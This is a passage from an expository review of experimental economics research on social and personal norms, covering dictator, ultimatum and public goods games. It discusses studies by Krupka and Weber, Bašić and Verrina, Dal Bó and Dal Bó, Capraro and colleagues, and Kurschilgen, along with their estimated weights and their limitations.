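Participants could also try to match each other in ways unrelated to morality, such as by all choosing the middle of the scale. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral rating to prevent this. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) later used the method with dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties, and found that the ratings didn't depend on the rater's role.

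To turn the ratings into numbers, Krupka and Weber scored them from −1 to 1 and took the average. This is the calculation for giving $4 out of $10:

| Rating | Score | Share of raters | Score × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate | −1 | 3% | −0.03 |
| Somewhat inappropriate | −1/3 | 30% | −0.10 |
| Somewhat appropriate | 1/3 | 61% | 0.20 |
| Very appropriate | 1 | 7% | 0.07 |
| **Average rating, N** | | | **0.14** |

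The averages then enter a regression that explains the choices of other people, who actually play the game. Each dictator contributes one row of data for every gift she could have made. The row records whether she chose that gift, how much money it would have left her, and its average rating. The regression finds the weights b and γ in

u = b · money + γ · N

that make the observed choices most likely. It assumes that people choose options with a higher utility more often, but not always.

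### The same divisions from a different start

In the standard game, the dictator started with $10 and the recipient with nothing. In a second version, both started with $5, and the dictator could give or take up to $5. The same eleven divisions were possible in both games, but raters thought worse of a dictator who ended up with $6 to $9 by taking than of one who ended up with the same amount by giving less than half.

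Krupka and Weber then had 106 students make these choices in private with real dollar bills. They estimated b at 0.656 and γ at 1.858, which gives the following utilities for some of the divisions.

| Dictator and recipient end up with | N, standard game | N, equal start | Utility, standard game | Utility, equal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 | 5.07 | 4.89 |
| $8 and $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 | 4.43 | 4.00 |
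| $6 and $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 | 4.20 | 3.77 |
| $5 and $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 4.90 | 5.01 |

Under the estimates, keeping everything has the highest utility in the standard game, and splitting equally does in the game with an equal start. The estimates imply 84 equal splits for every 100 dictators who keep everything in the standard game, and 113 with an equal start. The actual ratios were 50 per 100 in the standard game (8 dictators to 16) and about 113 per 100 with an equal start (18 to 16). The model therefore predicts the direction of the change correctly but overpredicts equal splits in the standard game. Choices that left the recipient with $1 to $4 fell from 46 per cent in the standard game to 28 per cent with an equal start, as Krupka and Weber had predicted from the ratings.

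Outcome-based preferences can't explain this difference. The dictators also can't have adjusted the ratings to excuse their choices, because other people gave the ratings. But the equal start may have affected more than the norm. It suggests that $5 already belongs to the recipient, and a dictator could respect other people's property without thinking about what society approves of.

The two weights can also be used to estimate how much following the norm is worth in dollars. Moving from a completely inappropriate action to a completely appropriate one raises N by 2, which is worth 2γ/b, or $5.66, to the average dictator. The weight on the norm did not differ significantly between the two versions, so there is no sign that people cared more about the norm in one version than in the other.

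Krupka and Weber's raters also judged actions in two earlier experiments. In Lazear and colleagues' experiment, dictators could leave with the whole $10 without the recipient learning about the game. Raters scored leaving −0.07 on average, compared with −0.80 for keeping $10 in the standard game, though they agreed less about leaving than about other actions. With the weights estimated from that experiment, this difference is worth about $2, which would help explain why people who give when they have to play prefer to leave when they can.

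In the other experiment, List's, some dictators could take $1 from the recipient. The ratings again predicted choices, but the norm's price was $2.67, compared with $5.68 in the experiment with the exit. Krupka and Weber describe people's willingness to pay for appropriate behaviour as fairly constant, and neither weight differed significantly between the experiments. But the $3 gap is large compared with the prices' standard errors ($0.98 and $0.39), so the price may depend on the game.

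### Asking for a person's own view

Experimenters can't reward honest reports of personal norms in the same way. If they paid Carla for matching other people's ratings, she would report what she expected the others to say. They also have no independent record of her opinion to check her answer against. They can only ask her to answer honestly and try to remove any reason she might have not to.

Bašić and Verrina, in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior* (working paper 2020, journal article 2024), measured both kinds of norm and then observed the same people's choices. First, 250 participants in Cologne rated actions online on a six-point scale. One set of questions asked about society's opinion, and participants earned 30 cents for each rating that matched the most common one. The other set asked for their own opinion, regardless of what others thought, and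 was unpaid. About four weeks later, they played the games for money in a laboratory. They had not known that they would face the choices they had rated.

There were four games:

- In the Dictator Game, participants divided €10.
- In a Dictator Game with a tax, they divided €12, but 40 per cent of anything they sent was lost. Sending nothing gave the largest total, and sending €7.50 left both players with €4.50.
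- In the Ultimatum Game, responders stated the lowest offer they would accept.
- In a punishment game, an onlooker with €5 could spend up to €2 to punish a dictator, who lost €3 for every euro spent.

Personal and social ratings were closely correlated (0.65 to 0.76). But a participant's two ratings of the same action differed in about half of cases (48 to 56 per cent, depending on the game). Some of these differences may be careless answers, but carelessness alone wouldn't help to predict what people did a month later.

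To see whether the differences mattered, Bašić and Verrina estimated the weights in

u = b · money + γ · S + δ · P

S is the person's belief about how appropriate society considers the action, and P is her own rating of it. Both range from −1 to 1. The table shows the results when choices were private. The last column, calculated from these weights, is the value in euros of moving from an action a person rates as completely wrong to one she rates as completely right.

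| Game | Money, b | Social norm, γ | Personal norm, δ | Price of the personal norm, 2δ/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator Game | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.40 | €3.85 |
| Dictator Game with a tax | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.77 | €4.53 |
| Ultimatum Game | 0.51 | 0.56 (not significant) | 0.82 | €3.19 |
| Punishment game | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.71 | €1.44 |
| All four | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.93 | €4.21 |

Personal norms predicted choices in every game, even after accounting for money and beliefs about society. They also had more weight than social norms in each game, although in the tax and punishment games the difference was small compared with the uncertainty of the estimates.

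The two weights are hard to compare because participants presumably know their own opinion better than society's. If their guesses about society are less accurate, the weight on the personal norm may include some of the social norm's influence, since the two norms are closely related. Bašić and Verrina therefore repeated the analysis using the average social rating instead of each person's guess, and their results held.

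The experimenters told about half of the participants at the start that they would later have to stand up, say their first name and read out their choices. Across all four games combined, these participants put roughly three times as much weight on the social norm as the others did (1.12 compared with 0.37), but almost the same weight on the personal norm. The difference came from the two dictator games and was not significant in the other two. Since chance determined which sessions were public, this is good evidence that an audience makes people care more about what society approves of. Bašić and Verrina didn't experimentally change anyone's personal norm, so they have no comparable evidence about its effect.

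Participants' ratings might match their choices only because they wanted to impress the experimenter with both. In a further experiment with 208 people, Bašić and Verrina compared the usual procedure with one in which the experimenters couldn't link anyone's choices to a name or face. Personal norms predicted choices about equally well under both, so a wish to impress the experimenter is unlikely to explain much of the result. A wish to be consistent with earlier answers is also an unlikely explanation, because the pattern remained when the researchers excluded participants who remembered the online part well.

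Another 160 participants rated actions in seven more games and ten everyday situations, such as calling in sick to extend a holiday. In the ordinary Dictator Game, people tended to find selfish actions more acceptable than they thought society did. When the recipient was a charity, or when the selfish action was a lie, they tended to be stricter than they thought society was. So we can't work out people's personal norms by adding a fixed amount to the social norm.

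### Contributing to a public good

In a public goods game, members of a group decide how much of their money to put into a pool that benefits everyone. In *Personal norms in the online public good game* (Catola, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2021), 164 people in the UK played once, in groups of four. Each had 10 tokens, and every token in the pool paid 0.6 tokens to each member. A contributor therefore lost 0.4 tokens for each token she put in, while the group as a whole gained 1.4.

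After choosing, participants said how much they thought a person ought to contribute. They also guessed how much the others had contributed on average (the descriptive norm) and how much the others thought people ought to contribute (the injunctive norm). They earned 10 pence for each correct guess. About 65 per cent had contributed exactly what they thought was right. Only about a quarter had contributed what they expected from others, and about a quarter what they thought others considered right.

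Catola and colleagues then put all three answers into a regression. People contributed about one token more for each extra token they thought they ought to contribute, and about 0.6 more for each extra token they expected from others. The coefficient for what they believed others considered right was slightly negative, perhaps because that answer overlaps so much with the other two.

This agrees with Bašić and Verrina's finding that personal norms matter, but they found that social norms still mattered in their private treatment. The studies also differ on how far apart the two norms are. Catola and colleagues' participants thought people ought to contribute much more than they believed the others considered right, whereas Bašić and Verrina found no average difference between personal and social norms in a public goods game. This may be because Bašić and Verrina asked about society, while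 Catola and colleagues asked about three anonymous strangers online, of whom people may expect less.

The order of the questions also weakens Catola and colleagues' evidence, because participants may have chosen answers that justified what they had just done. In a second experiment, 104 people who had not contributed anything gave similar answers on average. But people who contributed a lot could still have raised their answers while those who contributed little lowered theirs, leaving the average about the same.

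### Calling right what one already prefers

Even an honest rating given long before a choice may not influence it. Suppose Carla dislikes unequal payoffs, with a β of 0.6 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, and calls an equal split right because she likes it. Dan has a β of 0.3 and sees nothing wrong with keeping everything. Their ratings predict their choices perfectly, though neither thinks about right and wrong when choosing. Bašić and Verrina's main regressions can't rule this out, because they control for the chooser's payoff but not the other player's.

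Bašić and Verrina did test a similar possibility, that participants rated each action by how much they would like to choose it. If so, the ratings would already include the appeal of the money, and adding the payoffs shouldn't improve predictions of people's choices. It improved them in every game. But the ratings could still reflect only the unselfish part of what people want, such as Carla's dislike of inequality.

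When Catola and colleagues controlled for questionnaire measures of altruism and reciprocity, the coefficient on the personal norm fell only from 0.99 to 0.94. This is some evidence that personal norms are more than a sign of general kindness, though a short questionnaire can't measure everything a person cares about.

Krupka and Weber's comparison avoids the problem, because a dislike of unequal payoffs would have the same effect in both versions of their game. But they measured society's view rather than the dictators' own. Capraro and Vanzo's raters gave their own views of "steal", "boost" and the other verbs, but different people made the choices. In a stronger test, the same people would rate and choose in two versions of a game with identical payoffs. Researchers could then check whether people whose ratings differ more between versions also change their choices more.

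### Waiting at a red light

People who agree about the norm may still differ in how much they care about following it. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured this in *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016) with the task described earlier, in which a stick figure walks past five red traffic lights. Participants started with €8 and lost 8 cents a second. Waiting five seconds at every light cost them €2 in total and benefited nobody.

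Participants were told that the rule was to wait for green, and 62.5 per cent obeyed it at every light. When participants were told only that the lights would change after five seconds, 12.5 per cent waited as long in total. So most of the waiting came from the stated rule, not from a habit of stopping at traffic lights.

The link between waiting and cooperation depended on who was in the group. In one treatment, participants played a public goods game for ten rounds in groups of four. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov grouped them by how long they had waited, without telling them. The groups of people who had waited longest and the groups of those who had waited least both began by contributing about 58 per cent of their money. By the last round, the first groups contributed 64 per cent and the second 29 per cent.

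When the researchers formed groups without regard to waiting time, contributions fell to just over 40 per cent, and people who had waited longer didn't contribute more. If waiting measured altruism, they should have contributed more whatever group they were in. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov suggest that the norm is to contribute as long as others do, so people who respect it stop when the rest of the group stops. More direct evidence for this is weak, since people who had waited longer responded only slightly more to others' contributions (p = 0.08).

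The results in the other games were mixed:

| Game | What waiting predicted | What it did not predict |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator Game | Larger gifts, but the correlation was only 0.19 (p = 0.06) | – |
| Ultimatum Game | A higher lowest acceptable offer | The size of proposers' offers |
| Trust game | More money returned, when players were grouped by waiting time | The amount sent |

In the Dictator Game, the tenth of participants who had waited longest gave nearly twice as much as the tenth who had waited least, but each group had only seven people. Waiting didn't predict how much proposers offered or how much people sent in the trust game. One explanation is that even a person with little respect for norms may offer money if she expects the other player to reject a low offer or return a generous share.

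Kimbrough and Vostroknutov also had 205 other people rate the actions in these games by Krupka and Weber's method. Players who had waited longer in the task tended to give the rated norm more weight in their choices. This supports the idea that the task measures a general respect for norms.

The task is much like asking people to choose "Option 1" for no stated reason, and people who obeyed were somewhat more generous. We would expect this if some dictators give because they think the experimenter expects it. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov acknowledge that obedience in the task can be seen as a demand effect, but reply that people who care about an experimenter's demands are showing the sensitivity to norms that the task is meant to measure. That is a reasonable defence of a theory about social norms, but it helps the moral preference hypothesis less, because few people can believe that it is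 morally wrong to walk a stick figure past a red light.

Later experiments in *Why people follow rules* (2025) also controlled whether following or breaking a rule helped or harmed someone else, making it possible to separate respect for the rule from concern for others.

### Whether norms and norm-following last

If respect for norms is part of a person's character, it should be similar from one month to the next. Kimbrough, Krupka and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the stability of norms and norm-following propensity* with 1,468 pupils aged 11 to 15 in and around Belfast and in Bogotá. The pupils completed the same tasks twice, ten weeks apart. The study was part of a smoking-prevention project, which had no obvious bearing on these tasks.

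The researchers measured rule-following with a version of a more abstract task introduced by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018) in *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms*. Pupils sorted 50 virtual balls into two buckets. In Belfast, each ball earned 10 pence in the yellow bucket and 5 pence in the blue one, but the stated rule was to use the blue one. The share who put every ball in the blue bucket rose from about 31 to 36 per cent, and the average hardly changed.

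An average can stay the same while individuals change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. But more than 40 per cent of pupils sorted the balls in exactly the same way both times, and at most 10 per cent switched from complete obedience to complete disobedience or the reverse. So rule-following seems to be a moderately lasting trait, at least over ten weeks.

Norms were less stable. The pupils also rated gifts in a Dictator Game and were rewarded for matching the most common rating in their school year. On average, the ratings looked much like those of adults and changed little. But sorting the pupils statistically by their pattern of answers revealed five different views of the game.

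| View of the dictator's gift | Share of pupils at first | Share of these with the same view ten weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Half is best, and gifts get worse the further they are from half | 25% | 60% |
| Half is best, and all other gifts are about equally bad | 15% | 43% |
| Half is best, but other gifts are not so bad | 18% | 39% |
| Almost any gift is acceptable | 23% | 38% |
| The more the better | 19% | 52% |

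These percentages, calculated from the study's counts, mean that about 53 per cent of pupils changed their view. Some of them may only have moved across the boundary between two similar views. In Northern Ireland, pupils were more likely to change if few of their peers shared their view, but they agreed with one another no more at the end than at the start. Since the task rewarded them for guessing the common view, a change in their answers may mean that they were unsure what others thought rather than that their own opinion had changed.

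Krupka and Weber assume that everyone in a society shares one norm, so they treat disagreement between raters as error. The variety of views is a problem for that assumption, and it also shows why choices alone can't reveal the norm. Someone who thinks giving half is best and someone who thinks giving more is always better may both give half, because giving more costs money and the second person gains little approval for it.

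The pupils may have changed their answers more readily than adults would, and Kimbrough and colleagues didn't measure personal norms. If adults' personal ratings also vary from month to month, the four-week gap in Bašić and Verrina's design would lead them to underestimate how closely people's choices are related to their views at the time of choosing.

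## Asking people to do, or to say, what is right

People's moral ratings predict their choices, but a rating given weeks before a game doesn't show how thinking about right and wrong just before choosing affects the choice. To test this, experimenters give only some participants a moral prompt, which is an instruction or question that draws attention to what is right. They keep the options and payoffs the same for everyone.

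Experimenters have told people to do what is right, asked them to say what is right before they choose, and told them what others approve of. An instruction or a question gives people little information about what is right, so if it changes their choices, it has probably changed how much they care about morality at that moment rather than what they think morality requires. Learning what others approve of could change both.

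In Capraro and Perc's model, suppose Carla again rates sharing her $10 at 0.9 and keeping it at 0.1, but her μ is usually only 5. Sharing costs her $5 and gains her 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4, so she keeps the money. If a question about what is right raises her μ to 8 for a few minutes, sharing gains her 6.4 and she gives half, although her ratings haven't changed. If she cared only about payoffs, the question would make no difference.

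### Reminders and moral messages

Brañas-Garza (2007), in *Promoting helping behavior with framing in dictator games*, added one sentence to the end of the instructions, "Note that he relies on you". Dictators who read it gave significantly more than those who didn't. *Note that he relies on you* (Natural Rationality, 2007), a blog post about the experiments, reports that low offers became much rarer. But the added sentence doesn't mention right or wrong. It tells dictators something they already knew, and it may have made them feel responsible for the recipient or sorry for him.

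In *"Do the Right Thing": The Effects of Moral Suasion on Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2014) used messages that stated a moral standard. In their first experiment, 320 students at Berkeley played twenty rounds of a public goods game in pairs, changing partners within a group of eight after every round. Each player had 10 points per round to keep or contribute. The experimenters multiplied the pair's contributions by 1.4 and split the result equally, so a player got back 0.7 points for each point contributed.

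After ten rounds, each group saw one of five messages, picked at random. One stated the golden rule, that a moral action treats others as you would want them to treat you. Another stated the utilitarian standard, that a moral action maximises the total payoff. Both added that someone who followed the standard would contribute all 10 points. The other three were a suggestion to contribute everything, without giving a moral reason, a statement that game theory assumes people maximise their own payoffs, and a blank message.

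| Message | Change in contributions from round 10 to round 11 | Change in the average from the first ten rounds to the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Golden rule | +3.27 | +0.01 |
| Utilitarian standard | +2.50 | +0.37 |
| Suggestion without a moral reason | +1.93 | −0.84 |
| Blank | +0.54 | −0.82 |
| Self-interest | −0.09 | −1.08 |

The golden rule message immediately raised contributions from 1.11 to 4.38 points. The blank message also raised them a little, perhaps because people make a fresh start after a break. After subtracting that rise, the bare suggestion had about half the immediate effect of the golden rule message (1.39 points against 2.73). So naming an amount accounted for some of the effect, but not all. Over the last ten rounds, contributions were significantly higher with either moral message than with the suggestion.

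The effect faded, and by the last few rounds contributions were no longer significantly higher after a moral message. Contributions usually fall over time in such games, partly because players annoyed with selfish partners can only respond by contributing less. In a second experiment, with 136 students, Dal Bó and Dal Bó therefore let players pay a quarter of a point to deduct one point from their partner after each round. The golden rule message now raised contributions by 3.11 points, and ten rounds later they were still 1.93 points above their level before the message. With a blank message, contributions ended slightly below their level before the message.

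Over the last ten rounds, players who had seen the golden rule also punished more, so fear of losing points may have helped sustain contributions. In Mieth and colleagues' study, moral labels likewise increased cooperation only when partners could punish.

A message that everyone sees can also make players expect each other to contribute more. To find out how much this mattered, Dal Bó and Dal Bó ran a third experiment, with 136 participants, in which only some members of each group saw the golden rule. Participants knew that any other player had at most a 50 per cent chance of having seen the same message. The golden rule raised contributions by 1.52 points, significantly less than the 3.27 points in the first experiment.

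In a fourth experiment, with 264 students, half the players learned that their next partner had seen a blank message and didn't know what message they had seen. Those who had seen the golden rule raised their contributions by 2.10 points, compared with 0.26 for those who had seen a blank message. The golden rule gave them no reason to expect more from their partner, so it must have changed what they wanted to do. Dal Bó and Dal Bó conclude that moral messages affect behavior by changing both expectations and preferences. They can't tell whether the message changed people's view of the right contribution or made them care more about it.

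It is unclear how much expectations mattered. The golden rule had more effect in the fourth experiment, where the partner had certainly not seen it, than in the third, where the partner might have. If expectations mattered a lot, it should have had less. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, such as that players in the fourth had only one round left after the message.

### Asking for a judgement before the choice

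Dal Bó and Dal Bó told people what morality required, but Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, had participants judge this themselves. Just before the choice, they asked some American online workers what they personally thought was morally right in the situation, and others what they thought their society considered right. A control group made the choice without being asked either question.

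| Choice | Participants | Without a question | After a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator Game, share of 20 cents given | 282 | 21.2% | 30.6% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, share who cooperated | 257 | 32.9% | 48.0% |
| Second Dictator Game, with no new question | 172 | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Second game of the other kind, with no new question | 537 | 30.9% | 36.8% |

The first three differences were statistically significant. Players knew that their partner had the same instructions, so expectations about their partner could partly explain the increase in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not the increase in the Dictator Game.

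Asking people for society's view worked about as well as asking for their own. This makes it hard to attribute the effect to the personal norm in particular, although fewer than a hundred people per game were asked each question, too few to detect a modest difference. People who have to say what society thinks is right may also start to consider what they think themselves.

Capraro and colleagues tested whether the effect would last. It might have reversed, because in some earlier studies by other researchers, people behaved more selfishly after doing something good, as if they had earned the right to. But in the third experiment, participants who had answered the personal question went on to give more in a second Dictator Game with 40 cents, although nobody had asked them about that game.

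The evidence that the effect carries over to a different game is weaker. In the fourth experiment, participants played a Dictator Game and a Prisoner's Dilemma in either order, and only the first game came with a question. None of the four separate comparisons was significant, and one showed little sign of an effect (p = 0.889). When the researchers combined the four, the result was significant (p = 0.034). Their best estimate was that 63 per cent of the original effect carried over, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 to 122 per cent. All these choices were only minutes apart, so the experiments did not test whether the effect lasts until the next day.

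In the last experiment, run over three days in July 2016, 1,662 people earned 50 cents for a five-minute survey and could then donate some of it to charity. The charity was either Emergency, which treats victims of war, or Give for France, which helped victims of the attack in Nice that had just taken place. Before hearing about the charity, some participants answered a moral question about something else, either what to do on seeing a stranger in need or how to divide money in a Dictator Game. Average donations to Emergency were 8.3 cents with a moral question and 5.9 cents without one, and average donations to Give for France were 13.0 cents with one and 8.9 cents without. Across both charities, a moral question raised donations by about 44 per cent.

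That is a large proportion of a small amount, between two and four cents a person. But in one session participants could only give all 50 cents or nothing, and the question had a significant effect there too.

A question also makes people stop and think, and that alone might make them more generous. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Delaying and Motivating Decisions in the (Bully) Dictator Game*, tested this with 1,022 Americans who each divided 60 cents. Some had to wait 40 seconds before choosing, some had to wait and also write down a reason for their decision, and the rest had to do neither.

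| How the money started | Kept, choosing freely | Kept after waiting | Kept after writing a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 cents with the dictator | 36.1 cents | 35.3 cents | 33.6 cents |
| 30 cents with each person | 34.5 cents | 33.3 cents | 30.8 cents |

Waiting had no significant effect in either version of the game, so extra time probably doesn't by itself explain the effect of asking a moral question. Writing a reason made dictators keep significantly less when the money started equally divided, but not in the standard game. The instructions didn't mention morality, and perhaps people think of it unprompted only when the selfish choice means taking something from another person. Participants who had written a reason did not report clearly different views of what one ought to do, so writing seems to have changed what they did more than what they thought was right.

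### Telling people to do what is right

An instruction to act morally goes further than a question because it asks for a certain kind of choice, but it still leaves people to decide which choice is right. In *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025) used such an instruction in the Ultimatum Game and in a variant, the impunity game, in which a responder who rejects an offer loses her own share while the proposer keeps his. The proposer never learns of the rejection, so he risks nothing by making a low offer, much like a dictator in the Dictator Game.

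Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara expected morality to matter more in the impunity game, where fear of rejection doesn't already push proposers towards fair offers. They first tested this with 1,542 online workers dividing 10 cents. Each person played one of the games in both roles. Without seeing the actual offer, responders stated the lowest one they would accept. Participants then filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

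In the impunity game, each extra point on the questionnaire was associated with an offer about 0.45 cents higher. In the Ultimatum Game, scores had no detectable relation to offers. Responders with higher scores demanded slightly more, by 0.24 cents per point in the impunity game and 0.20 cents in the Ultimatum Game. However, the questionnaire has no questions about what is right in either game. Someone can score highly by objecting to disgusting acts and disloyal relatives, so a weak relation between scores and offers is little evidence about whether people offer what they think is fair.

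In the second study, an experiment, Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara told about half the participants to "please decide according to what you think is morally right", and gave the rest no such instruction. The sum was 10 pence, and the analysis included 1,030 people, who again played both roles.

| | Ultimatum Game, ordinary instructions | Ultimatum Game, moral instruction | Impunity game, ordinary instructions | Impunity game, moral instruction |
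|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | 4.79 | 4.95 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Proposers who offered half | 81% | 89% | 66% | 78% |
| Average lowest acceptable offer | 4.04 | 3.97 | 3.39 | 4.23 |
| Responders who demanded half | 47% | 50% | 37% | 56% |

The instruction significantly raised both offers and demands in the impunity game, but did not significantly raise either in the Ultimatum Game. Four in five Ultimatum Game proposers already offered half without the instruction, so it had little room to raise their offers, and its lack of effect need not mean that morality is irrelevant to them. With the moral instruction, average offers in the two games were almost identical, as we would expect if most people think half is right in both games and offers had differed only because of the threat of rejection.

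The responders' behaviour is harder to explain with payoffs. Suppose a proposer in the impunity game offers 3 of the 10 pence. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting has a utility of 3 − 4α, because the responder is 4 pence behind. Rejecting leaves her with nothing and the proposer with 7, for a utility of −7α. Accepting is better whatever her α, as it is for any other positive offer. A selfish person or someone with social-welfare preferences would also accept. Yet responders demanded 3.39 pence on average, and the moral instruction made them demand more.

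Some responders may have thought it wrong to go along with an unfair division, even if refusing hurt only themselves. But most proposers offered half, so a responder who demanded half usually lost nothing and never risked more than a few pence. Others may have thought they were being asked which offer would be fair. In the Ultimatum Game, rejecting an offer also takes money from the proposer, which a responder who thinks about morality may hesitate to do. That hesitation could have offset any greater wish to refuse unfair offers, leaving the average demand about the same.

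An instruction to do right could also make people less fair, if they think morality permits or requires them to favour their own side. In *"Do the right thing" for whom?*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2020) asked 502 Americans five questions. Half of the participants were asked about moral issues and the rest about other matters. Each person's "own group" was everyone who had given the same answer to at least three questions. Participants then made three decisions, dividing 100 points between themselves and a member of their own group, between themselves and a member of the other group, and between a member of each group. They then made the same decisions again with the instruction "do what you think is morally right".

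| Who received the points | First time | With the moral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Member of own group, from the participant | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| Member of other group, from the participant | 32.9 | 41.0 |
| Member of own group, when the participant got nothing | 62.5 | 57.2 |
| Member of other group, when the participant got nothing | 37.5 | 42.8 |

On average, participants gave more to both groups and favoured their own group less. But on the two measures of favouritism combined, 72 per cent of participants didn't change, while about 20 per cent became less partial and 7 per cent more partial.

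The 7 per cent might think loyalty is right, or they might have answered carelessly. Bilancini and colleagues found that those who became more partial with their own money at stake were also more likely to do so when dividing other people's money, and they take this as a sign of a real difference. But participants who answered erratically throughout could produce the same pattern. Some of the changes may also have come from repetition, because everyone received the instruction the second time and no group made the decisions twice without it.

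### Telling people what others approve of

People who don't care about doing right may still respond to learning what others think is right, because it tells them what will earn praise or blame. If that is the only reason people respond, they should do so only when others can see their choices. Schram and Charness tested this in *Inducing Social Norms in Laboratory Allocation Choices* (2015). Peers with no money at stake advised some dictators on what they ought to do, and some dictators made their choices in public. The advice changed public choices but not private ones.

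This agrees with Bašić and Verrina's finding about audiences. It seems to conflict with Human and Capraro's results in the Trade-Off Game, where a message about other players' moral views changed choices without an audience. The results may differ because the games do. In the Trade-Off Game, people choose between equality and a larger total, and other people's opinions can help them decide. In the Dictator Game, most people already think that giving half is right, so they learn little from advice, but onlookers can use it as a standard to judge them by.

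### When people disagree about what is right

Most of these experiments had an option that nearly everyone considered right, so a successful prompt moved people in the same direction. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, studied choices on which people hold opposing views. In Kurschilgen's model, a person wants to be close to three points: the action that earns her the most money (C), the action typical of her group (N) and the action she thinks right (M). Her utility from an action a is

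U = −c · (a − C)² − n · (a − N)² − m · (a − M)²

The weights c, n and m measure how much she cares about each. Her best action is the weighted average of the three points. If two people differ only in what they think right, their actions differ by m/(c + n + m) times the distance between their ideals.

Suppose the selfish action is at 0, one person's ideal is at 100 and another's is at −100, and neither cares what the group does (n = 0). If c is 3 and m is 1, they choose 25 and −25. If a moral question raises m to 3, they choose 50 and −50. Both are now less selfish, and the gap between them has doubled from 50 to 100.

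Kurschilgen tested this at the University of Bonn with 640 participants, half of them dictators. Each dictator made 36 choices between an option A and an option B that cost her 10 tokens (10 euro cents). Sometimes B raised the recipient's payoff and sometimes it lowered it. When the dictator was richer than the recipient, raising the recipient's payoff served both equality and efficiency. When she was poorer, the two came apart:

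| Choice for a poorer dictator | Option A (dictator, recipient) | Option B (dictator, recipient) | Reason to choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create money | 110, 120 | 100, 204 | A larger total |
| Destroy money | 90, 180 | 80, 96 | A smaller gap |

Some participants first said which option they found morally right in each of the 36 choices. They answered before they knew whether they would be dictators or recipients, and their answers did not affect anyone's pay. Kurschilgen analysed the 266 dictators whose choices were consistent with one another.

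Dictators sacrificed an average of 37 tokens over the 36 choices without the moral questions, and 71 with them. Fully pursuing either equality or efficiency would have cost them 180. This is good independent support for Capraro and colleagues' finding that asking about morality makes people less selfish, because it comes from a different team, laboratory and game. The choices also became more divided, with their standard deviation rising from 33 to 44 tokens when the dictator was the poorer player.

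The sacrifice rose by 92 per cent and the spread by 33 per cent. The model predicts that both would grow in the same proportion if everyone had the same weights, so people evidently didn't all respond alike. Perhaps those with the strongest convictions were already acting on them, and the questions mainly affected the rest.

Other dictators learned how more than a hundred earlier dictators had chosen in each task. Those choices were mostly selfish, so this descriptive norm offered an excuse to keep the money and might have made people's choices more alike. It had no significant effect on how selfish the choices were or how much they varied. The moral questions had about the same effect when dictators also saw the norm (giving rose from 32 tokens to 60, and the spread from 28 to 37).

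The stated opinions were more divided than the choices. Kurschilgen classified 47 per cent of the dictators who gave opinions as favouring efficiency, 18 per cent as favouring equality and 18 per cent as favouring whoever had least. Another 14 per cent thought it right to take the most money for themselves. When real money was at stake, most moved towards the selfish option but kept their general orientation. Being asked for their opinions made men's choices more efficient and women's more equal, which accounts for much of the increase in division.

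The division matters for the moral preference hypothesis because a rise in giving alone has many possible causes. A question about morality might make people feel kinder, or suggest that the experimenter hopes for generosity, and either would lead dictators to give more. Neither easily explains why some people paid to reduce a stranger's earnings from 180 tokens to 96, while others paid to raise a richer stranger's earnings further. If people want to do what they themselves think is right, drawing attention to morality should push them towards different choices whenever they disagree about what is right.

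The questions may instead have produced the same result by making dictators care less about their own money and more about the division they already liked, whether or not they thought of it as right. Both explanations rule out a fixed preference over payoffs, but this one doesn't involve a wish to do right. Dictators also saw their earlier answers on the screen as they chose, and may have wanted to be consistent. Since Kurschilgen asked for opinions only in the groups that received the prompt, we can't tell how closely the other dictators followed their own opinions.

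Only about a dozen dictators had called the selfish option right, and all but one of them then chose it. Being asked about morality therefore did not make them generous, though some may have called the selfish option right because they already planned to keep the money.

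## Whether the judgement causes the choice

The dictators who called the selfish option right and then chose it may have been acting on a moral judgement, or excusing a decision they had already made. The same doubt applies to generous people. Suppose Carla says that an equal split is right and gives half of her $10. Her answer and her gift could agree in four ways:

- She gives because she thinks it is right.
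- She gives for some other reason, and calls it right to justify what she did.
- Something else, such as a dislike of unequal payoffs, makes her both give and approve of giving.
- The question affects her. Thinking about what is right makes her give more than she otherwise would, or she wants her answer and her gift to be consistent.

The moral preference hypothesis requires judgements to cause at least some choices. Capraro and Rand argue that correlations such as Krupka and Weber's can't establish this, because people may justify what they want to do, or hidden factors may drive both judgements and choices. The hypothesis could still be true if these processes also occur. Justification is unlikely to explain the correlation in Krupka and Weber's main experiment, because different people made the ratings and the choices, but hidden factors could still explain it.

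### When the choice comes first

Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2025), in *Shaping Social Norms*, tested whether facing a choice changes people's judgements. In their online experiment, "active" observers made a decision about giving before judging how others had acted in the same situation, while "passive" observers only judged. The active observers' judgements were more polarised. Those who had given judged selfish behaviour more harshly and praised generosity more than passive observers did.

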